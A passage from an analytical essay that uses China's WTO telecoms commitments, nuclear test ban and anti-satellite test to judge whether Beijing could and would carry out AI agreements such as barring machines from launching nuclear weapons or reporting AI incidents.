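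Leaders had more trouble controlling what happened after an agreement was signed, and how much trouble seems to have depended on the kind of promise. The test ban required the laboratories to stop testing, and an explosion would have been hard to hide. To open the telecoms market, a ministry had to keep granting licences to companies it did not want, and it could obstruct them without openly disobeying anyone, for instance by asking for more capital.

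In AI, an order never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons resembles the test ban, though it would be harder to check. A promise to report AI incidents is more like the telecoms promise, because it would need the agencies' help every time. Xi's signature would therefore be better evidence that China would keep machines from launching nuclear weapons than that it would report incidents.

None of the three cases includes a Chinese official inventing an objection from another agency. Gill and Medeiros describe something more like an excuse in China's nuclear trade with Iran. In October 1992 China cancelled the sale of a research reactor and cited "technical reasons", but observers believed American opposition had directly influenced the decision. When Washington later asked Beijing to abandon a sale of two larger reactors, the two governments discussed how China could back out without losing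 face, according to an American official. Beijing has probably used convenient explanations to hide the political reasons for its decisions. But here it blamed technical problems rather than a ministry, and the explanation was meant to spare it embarrassment with Iran.

### The older cases and the six tests

The six tests for telling inability from unwillingness give mixed results when applied to these cases:

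- Does delay affect topics that Beijing likes? China badly wanted to join the WTO, yet its own ministries made the telecoms offer harder to deliver. This supports the constraint reading, although Clinton's refusal and the embassy bombing probably caused more of the delay in 1999.
- Do the same bodies coordinate at home? The cases offer no good comparison with domestic rules. The test ban does show that diplomats, scientists and soldiers could reach a common position, but they needed more than two years and a decision from above.
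- Does China promise others what it refuses Washington? European negotiators got no further than the Americans in the spring of 1999. This fits a real obstacle in Beijing better than a wish to deny something to the United States alone.
- Do agencies deliver once the leader decides? The weapons laboratories apparently did, while the telecoms ministry delivered much less than foreign companies had expected.
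- Does Beijing try to remove the obstacle? In 1997 the foreign ministry turned a division of 15 diplomats into an arms control department with about 40 officials, at a time when the government was cutting staff. Medeiros found that it did so partly because a department head would have more clout in negotiations with other agencies.
- Does China accept an offer that needs only one body? Nuclear testing comes closest, since a single military complex ran it and one order could end it. The scientists still argued for delay, so a commitment can be hard to win even when few agencies have to carry it out.

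The fifth result is some evidence against the view that Beijing has been trying hard to make its AI diplomacy work. The same arms control department now coordinates AI policy for the foreign ministry, but China has announced no comparable expansion for its AI work. However, the 1997 reform came after several years of demanding negotiations, and the AI talks have involved only a few meetings.

### Why three old cases can only prove so much

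These cases are a biased sample. The WTO deal and the test ban became famous because they succeeded, and the satellite test because outsiders could see the debris. They seldom hear about failures, as with China's domestic AI rules, so the record probably makes Chinese leaders look better at overruling their agencies than they are.

Jiang and Zhu also had to worry about rivals who could attack them for giving too much away. Xi has far fewer such rivals, so he should find it easier to impose an agreement on a reluctant ministry. If he does not impose one, his own unwillingness is a more likely explanation than it would have been for Jiang. He may also be less inclined to overrule the armed forces. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) argues that under Xi the PLA faces few barriers to the nuclear expansion it has long wanted.

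No single organisation is as clearly in charge of AI as Wu's ministry or the weapons laboratories were in the earlier cases. Jiang could end nuclear testing by ordering organisations that the state fully controlled to stop. Private companies build most of China's frontier models, and several agencies regulate them, so an order from Xi would have to go through many more organisations. The earlier cases are therefore a better guide to whether Xi could agree to something than to whether China would then carry it out.

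Outsiders also had to wait for answers, and the length of the wait depended on who was willing to talk.

| Case | What revealed the inside story | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | Press leaks and Fewsmith's analysis, then interviews with Long | Weeks for the dispute over telecoms; years for the final session |
| Test ban | Scholars' interviews with Chinese officials and specialists | Less than a year for the first interviews; four to six years for the published studies |
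| Anti-satellite test | Nothing conclusive; Chen's promotion is a clue | Still unsettled after almost 20 years |

Interviews with officials below the top level answered more questions than memoirs did. Medeiros spent ten months in Beijing in 2000, with an office at a state research institute, and interviewed people from the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the defence industry. Few foreign researchers could expect such access under Xi, so a comparable account of the AI talks may take considerably longer to appear than the four to six years it took for the test ban.
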